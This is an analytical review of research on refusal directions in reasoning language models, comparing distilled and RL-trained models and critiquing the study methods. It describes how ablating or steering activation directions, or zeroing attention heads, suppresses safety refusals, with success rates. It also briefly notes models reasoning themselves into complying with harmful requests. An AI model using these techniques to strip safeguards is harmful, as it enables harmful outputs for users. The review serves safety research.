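Small differences in wording had large effects. For a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.00 when the opening described someone asking the model for help, and 0.98 when the model was itself trying to figure out how someone might do it. With the same two openings, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.13 and 1.00. Across all 28 openings the researchers list for six prompts, the two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.95, although the Qwen student complied somewhat more overall.

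These students were both trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, but Meta and the Qwen team pretrained their base models separately, so the pattern cannot have come from a shared base model. Most likely, chains of thought in those examples that began by reporting a suspicious request tended to end in a refusal, and both students learned the association. Part of a student's refusal behavior would then come from its teacher's text, though the student could still carry it out with a refusal direction that its base model already had.

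Alternatively, a sentence that treats the request as coming from a suspicious stranger might make almost any model refuse. Trying the openings on Qwen3-8B, which had a different teacher, would help rule this out. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested transfer only from the Llama student to the Qwen student and did not try the openings on R1 itself.

The R1 students' second habit, skipping their reasoning on some prompts, almost certainly comes from their training text. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave the 1.5B, 7B and 32B Qwen students prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The students left their reasoning block empty on 60% to 75% of these prompts, compared with 2% to 5% of harmful ones. Qwen's pretraining would not have taught the base models to open and immediately close DeepSeek's reasoning markers, so the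 students must have learned this during distillation.

Cyberey and Evans extracted a vector for this behavior from the 7B student. Pushing activations along it made the model skip its reasoning, and pushing them the other way made it reason. The vector is not a refusal direction, because the student skipped reasoning on 75% of the sensitive prompts but skipped and refused on only 31%. On many of the rest, it answered in line with the Chinese government's position. Because nearly all of its refusals on these prompts came without reasoning, a refusal direction computed from political prompts could easily capture the skipping instead.

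### Ablating refusal directions

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions from all four models. Arditi and colleagues had subtracted the mean for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead compared prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, all from the same collection of harmful and borderline prompts. This should pick up less of the difference between harmful and harmless subject matter, although the refused prompts were presumably still more harmful on average.

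They computed two directions per model. For the end-of-prompt direction, they averaged activations over the template tokens between the request and the chain of thought (CoT). For the CoT direction, they averaged over every token of the chain of thought. They chose the layer whose direction suppressed refusal best while leaving the output coherent, which was layer 15 or 17 for the end-of-prompt directions and between 19 and 23 for the CoT ones. Then they ablated each direction at all layers and positions.

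The main test used 24 prompts that all four models refused before the intervention. Answers that never finished counted as 0.

| Model | Score after ablating CoT direction | Score after ablating end-of-prompt direction | Unfinished outputs, no ablation | Unfinished, CoT | Unfinished, end-of-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
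| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.519 | 0.562 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 39.9% |

The CoT direction worked far better in the Llama student, while the end-of-prompt direction worked slightly better in the other three models. The token positions that matter therefore differ even between two students of the same teacher. The differences between the two directions in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are small for a test with 24 prompts, and four models are far too few to average by training route.

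The end-of-prompt score for gpt-oss-20b averages finished and unfinished outputs. Ablation left 39.9% of the outputs unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or reduced to gibberish, and these count as 0. The finished outputs must therefore average about 0.94, which is almost complete compliance.

The larger gpt-oss-120b seems to behave similarly. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies separate directions in that model for harm, refusal, and a mismatch between the prompt and the chain of thought. The refusal direction separated activations best, but steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly. Steering along the mismatch direction changed whether the model acted on its own reasoning. RL and deliberative alignment are again possible causes.

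Ablation looks more effective across the full set of 487 held-out prompts, and gpt-oss-20b no longer stands out as resistant. The table shows the share of prompts refused, where a prompt counts as refused if its average score is below 0.4.

| Model | No ablation | End-of-prompt direction ablated | CoT direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
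| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The difference arises partly because the 24 prompts are unusually hard cases, which even the permissive R1 students refused. The threshold also contributes, because a prompt that a model refuses half the time and fully complies with the other half averages 0.5 and counts as answered in the table. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models, which is fair for the hard prompts but less clearly supported by the full set.

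### The cost to other abilities

Ablating the CoT direction lowered 10 of 12 scores on hard reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. The tests were a set of graduate-level science questions, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles and AIME 2025. In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, most scores barely changed.

The two results are hard to compare because the chat-model tests were easier and needed much shorter answers. Removing any direction from every layer at every token might disturb a long chain of thought, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not ablate a random direction to check. They also did not run these tests with the end-of-prompt direction, which comes from the same part of the prompt as the chat-model directions. So we can't tell whether refusal is more entangled with reasoning in these models or long reasoning is just easier to damage.

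The cosine similarity between a model's two directions was generally low, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. But the directions also come from different kinds of text. A chain of thought that leads to refusal contains many remarks about law, ethics and risk, so an average over its tokens will partly reflect those subjects. For this reason, Yamaguchi and colleagues called the chain-of-thought direction a "caution" direction in the first version of the study. They also found that intervening on the chain of thought alone was enough to control the final answer. Ablating this direction may work mainly by keeping cautious sentences out of the chain of thought, which leaves no warnings there to influence the answer.

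### Steering with and without the chain of thought

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the text, studying only R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed one refusal direction at the last template token before the chain of thought, using 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones, and another at the token that closes the chain of thought. To steer the model toward compliance, they subtracted a multiple of the direction at one layer and every token position.

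The test set was 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused.

| Chain of thought | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | End-of-prompt direction | 39% |
| Original | End-of-CoT direction | 43% |
| Removed | End-of-prompt direction | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | End-of-prompt direction | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% |

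When the original chain of thought was kept, including the model's reasons for refusing, steering made the model answer less than half of the requests. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under the same steering, it answered 94%. With the new chain of thought kept but steering switched off, it answered 48%. If steering and the new chain of thought acted independently, the model would answer about 68% with both, so they appear to reinforce each other.

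Yang and colleagues interpret the 70% result as evidence that the original chain of thought actively counteracts steering. But deleting the chain of thought might by itself make the model more compliant, and their table doesn't include the condition that would test this, the model with neither a chain of thought nor steering. Cyberey and Evans's results are slight evidence against this possibility, since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 22 of the 26 harmful prompts on which it spontaneously skipped its reasoning. However, that is a different student model, and it was not forced to skip its reasoning.

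Measurement error is a smaller problem. Yang and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test answers, so the gap between 39% and 43% is not meaningful, but the gap between 39% and 94% is. They also did not test which sentences in the chain of thought affected whether the model complied. Steered chains of thought seemed to leave out ethical objections, but they did not remove those objections from an unsteered chain of thought to see whether the model would then comply.

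Differences in method may explain why Yang and colleagues got 94% while Yamaguchi and colleagues got a score of only 0.294 by ablating an end-of-prompt direction in the same model. Both teams let the model write a new chain of thought, but Yang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which gives a direction that includes the recognition of harm. They also subtracted a vector, which can push activations well past the neutral point, whereas ablation only removes a component. Their score counted any compliance, while StrongREJECT also rewards detail. The low score from ablation is therefore poor evidence that R1-Distill-Llama-8B lacks a refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

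Further training can change how much the chain of thought matters. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained reasoning models so that a disguised harmful request produces the same activations as the plain request at the start of the reply. After this training, their Qwen3-8B could still refuse when given a compliant chain of thought from the original model. They also found a single direction that controls refusal. Adding it to the original model caused refusals of disguised requests, and subtracting it from the trained model restored compliance. A direction at the start of the reply can therefore control refusal in a reasoning model, though the researchers had trained the model at exactly those tokens.

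### Several directions in Qwen3

In an October 2025 research note, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, Thomas Winninger examined whether refusal involves more than one direction. He sorted about 1,200 harmful prompts into 74 topics and computed refusal directions by topic, which gave 12 directions with cosine similarities of around 0.3 between them. Ablating one direction did little in the larger Qwen3 models, and ablating several reduced refusal further.

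In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) replaced the topics with a more general method. It trains a nonlinear classifier on last-token activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with similar wording. It then finds the directions in which small changes to the activation most alter the classifier's output. Ablation removes the first of these directions completely and the others in proportion to their importance. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful help on HarmBench requests.

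| Model | No ablation | One direction, difference in means | One direction, new method | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

In Qwen3-8B, ablating one direction had little effect, and ablating three brought the share of harmful answers to 62%. Ablating random directions did not have this effect, except in the smallest model, where it raised the share from 22% to 45%. Qwen3-14B still refused most requests after ablating five directions, and its general-knowledge score fell, which Winninger could not explain.

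The additional directions are probably not refusal directions in their own right. When Winninger added each direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B, only the first reliably caused refusals of harmless requests. The second caused a few refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and the rest did almost nothing. The ablation was also much less effective without the first direction. The others may represent particular harmful subjects, or correct for errors in the estimate of the first.

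In other experiments on the same models, ablating one direction was enough to prevent most refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a single end-of-prompt direction in Qwen3-8B, which cut its refusal rate from 60.0% to 8.5%. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating a single direction in Qwen3-14B raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and that adding the direction cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

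The choice of layer may account for much of this disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer where ablation worked best, while Winninger chose the layers where the classifier was most accurate, and ablation may work better at other layers. Winninger calls this selection method extremely basic and warns that results depend heavily on how one measures refusal. A judge's scores change with its instructions, and a model may refuse at first and then give harmful details thousands of tokens later.

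*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) helps reconcile the findings. It reports that a single direction is enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, but that any one of several directions works about equally well. A model can therefore have several refusal directions even if removing one is enough. In more general contexts, even five directions together did not reliably steer refusals.

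Interventions can also reduce refusals on political subjects without reducing refusals on safety grounds. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced refusals of politically sensitive questions from 92% to 24% in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model, while the score on a safety test stayed at 99%. This was the best of several settings, and most of the others lowered the safety score, in the worst case to 81%.

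All four Qwen3 models in Winninger's experiments are distilled. Any evidence from them that larger reasoning models need more directions is therefore about distilled Qwen3 models of increasing size, and it can't show what RL does. The experiments also did not include the base models from which the Qwen team trained these models.

### R1, QwQ-32B and the missing transfer test

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds or ablates a refusal direction in DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. Researchers have trained linear probes on QwQ-32B, but probes only read a model's activations and don't change them. The evidence about refusal directions in RL-trained models therefore comes mostly from gpt-oss, whose safety training differs greatly from R1's.

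The interpretability company Goodfire has steered R1 itself, though not along a refusal direction. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), the company trained sparse autoencoders on R1, networks that break an activation into a large number of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. Strengthening a division feature, for example, could make R1 divide when the user had asked it to multiply.

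Goodfire found that steering R1 failed when it started at the beginning of the chain of thought, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay," and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this stock opening almost as part of the prompt. All 28 openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues list for the Llama student also begin with "Okay" or "Alright". A refusal experiment on R1 that intervenes only up to the usual end-of-prompt tokens might therefore fail even if R1 has a usable refusal direction a sentence later.

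Goodfire also found that steering some features more strongly made R1 return to its original behavior before its output became incoherent at even higher strengths. Goodfire guesses that R1 detects that something is wrong and corrects for it, but had not investigated this systematically. A test at a single strength could therefore miss a direction that works at a lower one.

No one appears to have tested the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the distilled R1 student from the same family. Cyberey and Evans computed refusal vectors for both chat models, and steering with them lowered the average probability of refusal on one test from 92% to 11% in the Llama model and from 91% to 6% in the Qwen model. They also steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but with a vector from its own activations.

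*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026), the nearest published result, describes the refusal direction in one model as a mixture of simpler concepts, then reconstructs it in another model by mixing the corresponding concepts there. In the reasoning model GLM-4.6V, removing the reconstructed direction cut the refusal rate to 1% without a significant loss of mathematical or coding ability. This suggests that refusal is made up of similar concepts in different models. But because the direction is reconstructed in the second model's own coordinates, the method can work even if the two models share no trained weights, so its success is not evidence that one model inherited its refusal direction from the other.

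Testing a chat model's vector directly in an R1 student would take little compute. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a single data-center GPU for their resampling and ablation experiments on all four models. The main complication is the chat template, because DeepSeek's students use DeepSeek's marker tokens instead of Llama's or Qwen's. The last token before the reply therefore differs between the student and the chat model. If the vector fails at that position, the cause could be the template rather than the student's refusal geometry. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving both models the same plain-text format. They should also let the student rewrite its chain of thought, since the results from Yang and colleagues show that keeping it fixed can hide much of an intervention's effect.

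The same experiment would be most informative on R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the only student built from a chat model. It would test whether a refusal direction survived distillation, not just whether two models trained from the same base have something in common.

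## Probes and safety tests across many released models

Researchers have intervened on the activations of only a handful of reasoning models. Studies that cover more models use less demanding methods. Some train linear probes to read refusal from activations, and others count unsafe answers. Differences they find between distilled and RL-trained models may not come from the training route, because released models differ in many other ways.

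### A sudden drop before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, examined ten reasoning models, five of which they classed as RL-trained and five as distilled. Their probe turns an activation h into a probability of refusal:

P(refusal) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues call this probability the refusal score.

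The refusal examples were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had declined. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens. The other examples were harmless UltraChat requests with ordinary answers. For each example, they recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of the marker that closes the chain of thought. With 256 examples, the probe reached more than 95% accuracy on held-out data, and it also did well on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

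They then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought. On harmful requests, the scores of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose to a plateau that lasted for most of the chain of thought, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Yin and colleagues call the drop a refusal cliff and conclude that these models intend to refuse for most of their reasoning, but that something suppresses the intention just before they answer.

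### What the plateau may represent

The plateau could equally show that the model recognizes harm. All the refused requests in the training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so a probe could score well by detecting either harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. A cleaner probe would compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered.

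Yamaguchi and colleagues' results also favor this reading. They found that whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B will comply is often settled within the first sentence or so of its chain of thought. If it is settled that early, a high score near the end of a chain that leads to compliance is very unlikely to be an intention to refuse. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose theirs because the outcome varied.

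Reasoning models can recognize harm and comply anyway. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on harmless mathematics or code produce reasoning that justifies helping, for example by assuming that the user has a good reason to ask. Consistent with this, Yin and colleagues found that when they cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

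The drop is less surprising given that the probe was trained to predict refusal at the exact position where the drop ends. If the probe is accurate, its average score there must be low for a model that goes on to answer many harmful requests, and high for a model that refuses them. So the link between the drop and poor safety is partly built into the measurement. Scores in the middle of the chain of thought are less reliable, because the probe was not trained on activations from there.

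Another concern is that the probe uses activations from the last layer. These largely determine the next token, so the probe may detect that the model is about to write "I'm sorry" rather than whatever led it to refuse. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason.

A probe's high accuracy also means little without a baseline, because AdvBench and UltraChat requests read so differently that a classifier given only the text might separate them as well as the probe does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes such a baseline for models that decline to answer trivia questions. In a Llama model, the probe beat the best prediction from the prompt's text by 18 points on one set of questions and 25 on another. Yin and colleagues report no comparable figure.

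### Attention heads that lower the score

Yin and colleagues went beyond the probe by looking for components that cause the drop. Each layer's attention consists of many heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens in parallel. They took what a single head adds to the residual stream at the cliff and fed it to the probe on its own:

s = wᵀΔh + b

A head with a low s pushes the score toward compliance. Only a small fraction of heads did this strongly. Setting the output of the most suppressive 3% of heads to zero reduced the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from about 32% to below 10% for both students.

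This is causal evidence that the heads affect compliance, and it doesn't depend on how we interpret the probe. But Yin and colleagues don't report ablating random heads as a control or testing whether the edited models also refuse harmless requests. They limited the ablation to 3% in this test because removing more heads can make the output collapse, and a collapsed output would count as harmless. They also did not look for the same heads in the students' parent checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the heads already lowered refusal before distillation or gained that role through it.

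### Training route or safety training?

Yin and colleagues associate the cliff with poor safety performance, not with distillation. But the two models they analyze in most detail are distilled, and the two they name as having little or no cliff are in their RL group. The table compares their grouping with the reported training histories. A dash marks models they don't single out when discussing the cliff.

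| Model | Group in the study | Reported training | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | RL | Short supervised stage, then RL | — |
| Qwen3-Thinking | RL | RL in the flagships, distillation in smaller sizes | Little or none |
| Skywork-OR1 | RL | Distillation from R1, then RL | — |
| Phi-4-reasoning | RL | Imitation of o3-mini, starting from a chat model | Little or none |
| Hermes 4 | RL | Supervised examples | — |
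| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | Distillation from R1 | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | Distillation from R1 | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | Distillation from R1 | — |
| RealSafe-R1-7B and 8B | Distilled | Distillation from R1, then supervised safety training | — |

At least two of the labels look wrong, since Phi-4-reasoning and Hermes 4 reportedly had no RL stage. The study's reference for Hermes 4 is a 2018 book about the Greek god, called *Hermes*, so it doesn't support the label.

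Neither model named as having little or no cliff is therefore a clear example of RL training. Phi-4-reasoning may have kept the refusal training of its parent, the chat model Phi-4. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 models and gave Phi-4 99.0 out of 100 for safety alignment, among the highest scores. The two R1 students with a cliff had no chat-model parent, because DeepSeek built them from base models.

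The RealSafe models are the best way to separate the two explanations. They are R1 students that another team trained further on examples of reasoning about safety, a method that *SAVeR²* (2026) classifies as supervised fine-tuning. They had the same distillation as the ordinary students and no RL. They should still have a cliff if distillation causes it, but a smaller one or none if the cause is weak safety training.

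Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment but measured only behavior. They fine-tuned the two ordinary students on safety examples and measured how often they gave harmful answers on JailbreakBench. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced the rate from 32.0% to 2.5% in the Llama student and from 31.2% to 1.0% in the Qwen student. Training on only the 700 examples with the steepest cliff reduced it to 5.0% and 3.0%, respectively. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by a point or less.

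Distilled models can therefore learn to refuse reliably without any RL. The small number of examples needed suggests that the students already represented harm and mainly had to connect it to refusal. Yin and colleagues don't report probing the models again afterward, so we don't know whether the cliff disappeared. They also had no comparison group trained on 700 random examples, which might have worked equally well.

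Supervised safety training doesn't always work this well. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that imitating safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 barely improved safety until the researchers dealt with five risky patterns in the data. *Beyond SFT* found that RL aimed at safety gave more consistent gains than supervised training. The effect of these methods on refusal seems to depend on what the training examples contain and what the reward measures.

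### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for most of the checkpoints.

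| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | — |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% | — |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | — |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
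| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | Above Base |

In the Think model, most of the improvement over the base came by the end of supervised training. DPO and RL together then changed the rate by only 1.3 to 1.5 points, in opposite directions on the two tests. DPO raised the rate, and RL brought it back down on SORRY-Bench. A 1.5-point change on AILuminate's 1,200 prompts could easily be sampling error.

Karouzos and colleagues warn that comparing Think with Instruct can't isolate the effect of reasoning training on safety, because the two branches differ in data and objectives. They also note that Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint. Instruct's lower rate therefore shows the effect of further supervised training on a model that had already learned to reason.

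The five RL-Zero models share a base and are all RL-trained in the strictest sense, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench differ by up to 45 points depending on what the developers rewarded. Researchers who used only the instruction-following version to represent RL would conclude that RL makes a base model much safer, while those who used only the general version would conclude the opposite.

Similar differences appear among larger models. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8 for resistance to jailbreaks and gpt-oss-120b scored 91.9, although both were trained with RL that rewarded safety. We can therefore infer little about how safely an RL-trained model behaves unless we also know what the reward covered and what other safety training the model had.

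None of these figures measures refusal geometry. The RL-Zero models could share one refusal direction and activate it to different degrees, or each could have a different direction. The unsafe rate is also an inexact measure of refusal, because a model can fail to give substantive help by misunderstanding the request or rambling. Such answers may partly explain the 10.3% for the instruction-following model.

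### Changing behavior without changing weights

Qwen3 models can answer with their chain of thought switched on or off, which makes it possible to compare the two modes in a single set of weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found more unsafe answers with it on at all four sizes tested:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
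| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the 8B model was not statistically significant. But the 1.7B model's nine-point gap is larger than many differences that researchers attribute to training, and training can't have caused it. When a reasoning model is less safe than a related chat model, part of the gap may come from the act of writing a chain of thought.

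The effect isn't universal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and their open refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 points. The style of refusal sometimes changed more. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave bare refusals 8.9% of the time, down from 18.3% with it off, and appealed to ethics more often.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, counted a response as safe only if both the chain of thought and the answer were safe. By that standard, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 7.0% without thinking to 21.9% with it. Judged on the answers alone, the rate rose to 13.3%. More than half of the increase therefore came from harmful material in the chain of thought, which is absent when the model answers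 directly.

### Comparisons across many families

Li and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 32 open models from 13 families, 56 jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million queries. The three safest models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, and the R1 students were one of the three most vulnerable families. This gap may reflect differences between developers as well as between RL and distillation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss extensively to refuse, whereas DeepSeek documented no safety training for its students.

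Comparisons between R1 students and their starting models are more informative. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation systematically degrades safety, and their clearest case is the 70B Llama student. When they added text imitating the start of a compliant chain of thought to each AdvBench request, 58.6% of the student's responses were unsafe, compared with 7.9% for the chat model it started from. We would expect this student, more than the others, to inherit refusals, so the result shows that distillation can override much of a chat model's safety training.

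Three things complicate that figure. Li and colleagues name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting model, while DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so some of the rise may reflect a difference between Llama versions. The student's score includes its chain of thought, while the chat model doesn't write one. The student could also still have the chat model's refusal direction intact but comply because of its chain of thought.

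The Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B pairs don't fit the conclusion. With the same kind of added text, distillation made the students safer than their starting models. On SORRY-Bench, for example, a later DeepSeek student related to Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 9.0% of requests, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. When Li and colleagues instead put a compliant opening into each model's response, the rates were nearly equal, at 37.3% and 36.5%.

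Li and colleagues also compared instruct and thinking models that share a pretrained base, including pairs from the Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B families. The thinking models were generally less safe without an attack, but they held up better when the attacker supplied the opening of the response. Because the safety data, rewards, amount of training and other parts of post-training can all differ within a pair, the comparison can show that post-training matters but not which part is responsible.

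A single developer's post-training can also improve a great deal in a few months. Under the attack that adds text to the request, Qwen3-30B-A3B from April 2025 gave unsafe responses to 16.8% of SORRY-Bench requests, and the thinking version from July did so for 2.0%. If a newer RL-trained model is safer than an older distilled one, the difference could therefore come from general progress on safety rather than from the training method.

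*When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) compares 18 models, including several pairs of reasoning and chat models. Some pairs are more closely matched than others. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but QwQ-32B is paired with Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than twice its size. The study also covers R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which would be a better match for QwQ-32B because the two reportedly share a base model.

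### Similar directions in dissimilar activations

Deniz and colleagues gave 50 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, its R1 student, and a student that the Cogito project made with another distillation method, IDA. They computed the cosine similarity between each student's last-layer activation and the original model's. The average was 0.094 for the R1 student and 0.834 for the Cogito student. With Qwen2.5-14B as the original model, the averages were 0.069 and 0.532.

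Deniz and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since R1's students imitated fixed text while IDA corrects the student on its own outputs. The two methods also used different data, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. It does show that distilled models, like RL-trained ones, are not a uniform class.

A cosine near zero doesn't rule out an inherited refusal direction, because the prompts asked the models to judge the sentiment of altered sentences, which has nothing to do with refusal. The cosine at the last layer also depends heavily on which word comes next, and an R1 student is about to start a chain of thought where another model would start its answer.

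Another reason is that distillation could change a large component of the activations that all prompts share, while leaving the difference between harmful and harmless prompts unchanged. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation (10, 1) in the original model and (0, 1) in the student, while a harmless request gives (10, −1) in the original and (0, −1) in the student. For each request, the cosine between the two models' activations is about 0.10. Subtracting harmless from harmful gives (0, 2) in both models, so their refusal directions are identical.

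### From a probe to inheritance

A probe's weights can also differ from the direction that causes refusal. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation triggers refusal but also contains noise n, and the second coordinate contains only the same noise. Harmful requests give (2 + n, n) and harmless ones give (n, n). The best probe has weights (1, −1), which separate the two groups perfectly because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. But ablating that direction turns the harmful activation (2, 0) into (1, 1), which removes only half of the trigger. Probes therefore can't replace interventions like those by Yamaguchi and colleagues.

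Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of the model they were studying, so it can't show whether a student inherited its refusal representation from its parent. A probe trained on the parent and applied unchanged to the student would give better evidence. Du and colleagues tested truthfulness this way. For refusal, the probe would need to be trained on harmful requests that the parent sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Otherwise, it might transfer only because both models recognize harm. The parent would also have to refuse often enough to provide examples, which makes the 70B Llama student and its chat-model parent the most practical pair. If the probe transferred, ablating its direction in the student would show whether the student still uses that direction to refuse.

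## How pooling the two routes distorts conclusions

The intervention and probing studies each cover one to ten reasoning models, but readers naturally generalize their results to reasoning models as a whole. If a study pools distilled and RL-trained models, its average can mislead in several ways, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### The average depends on the mix

Suppose a method for removing refusal works on 90% of distilled models and 40% of RL-trained ones. A team whose test suite is four-fifths distilled should find a success rate of 80%, while a team whose suite is four-fifths RL-trained should find 50%:

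0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

Both teams measured correctly, yet the second appears to have failed to replicate the first. Neither figure describes either kind of model.

The mix of models can also reverse a comparison between methods. A rival method that works on 80% of distilled models and 30% of RL-trained ones would be worse than the original method on both. But if it were tested on the mostly distilled suite, it would score 70% and appear better than the original method, which scores 50% on the other suite.

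Researchers' hardware probably determines which models they test. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters fits on a single data-center GPU, but R1, with 671 billion, does not, and many of the small open reasoning models are distilled. Three of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested were distilled. An average for "reasoning models" may therefore mostly reflect small distilled ones.

### Students of one teacher are not independent

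Adding more distilled models makes an average look more precise, but models with the same teacher partly repeat the same evidence. Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several people from one household. If n models fall into groups of m, the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation among models that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, each model counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all the models in a group give the same result, so the whole group counts as one observation.

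With ρ = 0.8, two R1 students count as 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent models. All six count as 6 / 5, or 1.2, and adding more students could never raise the total above 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Treating the six as independent would give a standard error less than half the correct size.

The 0.8 is only an illustration. No one appears to have estimated ρ for refusal geometry, and it may differ a lot from one measurement to another. Before any safety fine-tuning, the Llama and Qwen students that Yin and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to similar shares of JailbreakBench prompts (32.0% and 31.2%) but to very different shares of WildJailbreak prompts (19.0% and 38.0%).

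Models from one family also resemble each other. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models by the unusual answers they gave. Of the 93 models that had a relative in the set, 56 were most similar to a model from their own family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) shows that similar models add less information. Four models that tended to give the same answers scored 0.60 when they voted, while four from different groups scored 0.76.

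R1-Distill-Qwen-7B belongs to two groups, R1's students and the Qwen family. *ReJump* (2025) found that the structure of a distilled model's reasoning was usually closer to its teacher's than to its base model's. That suggests the teacher influences a student's output more than the base model does, but the refusal direction could depend more on the base model.

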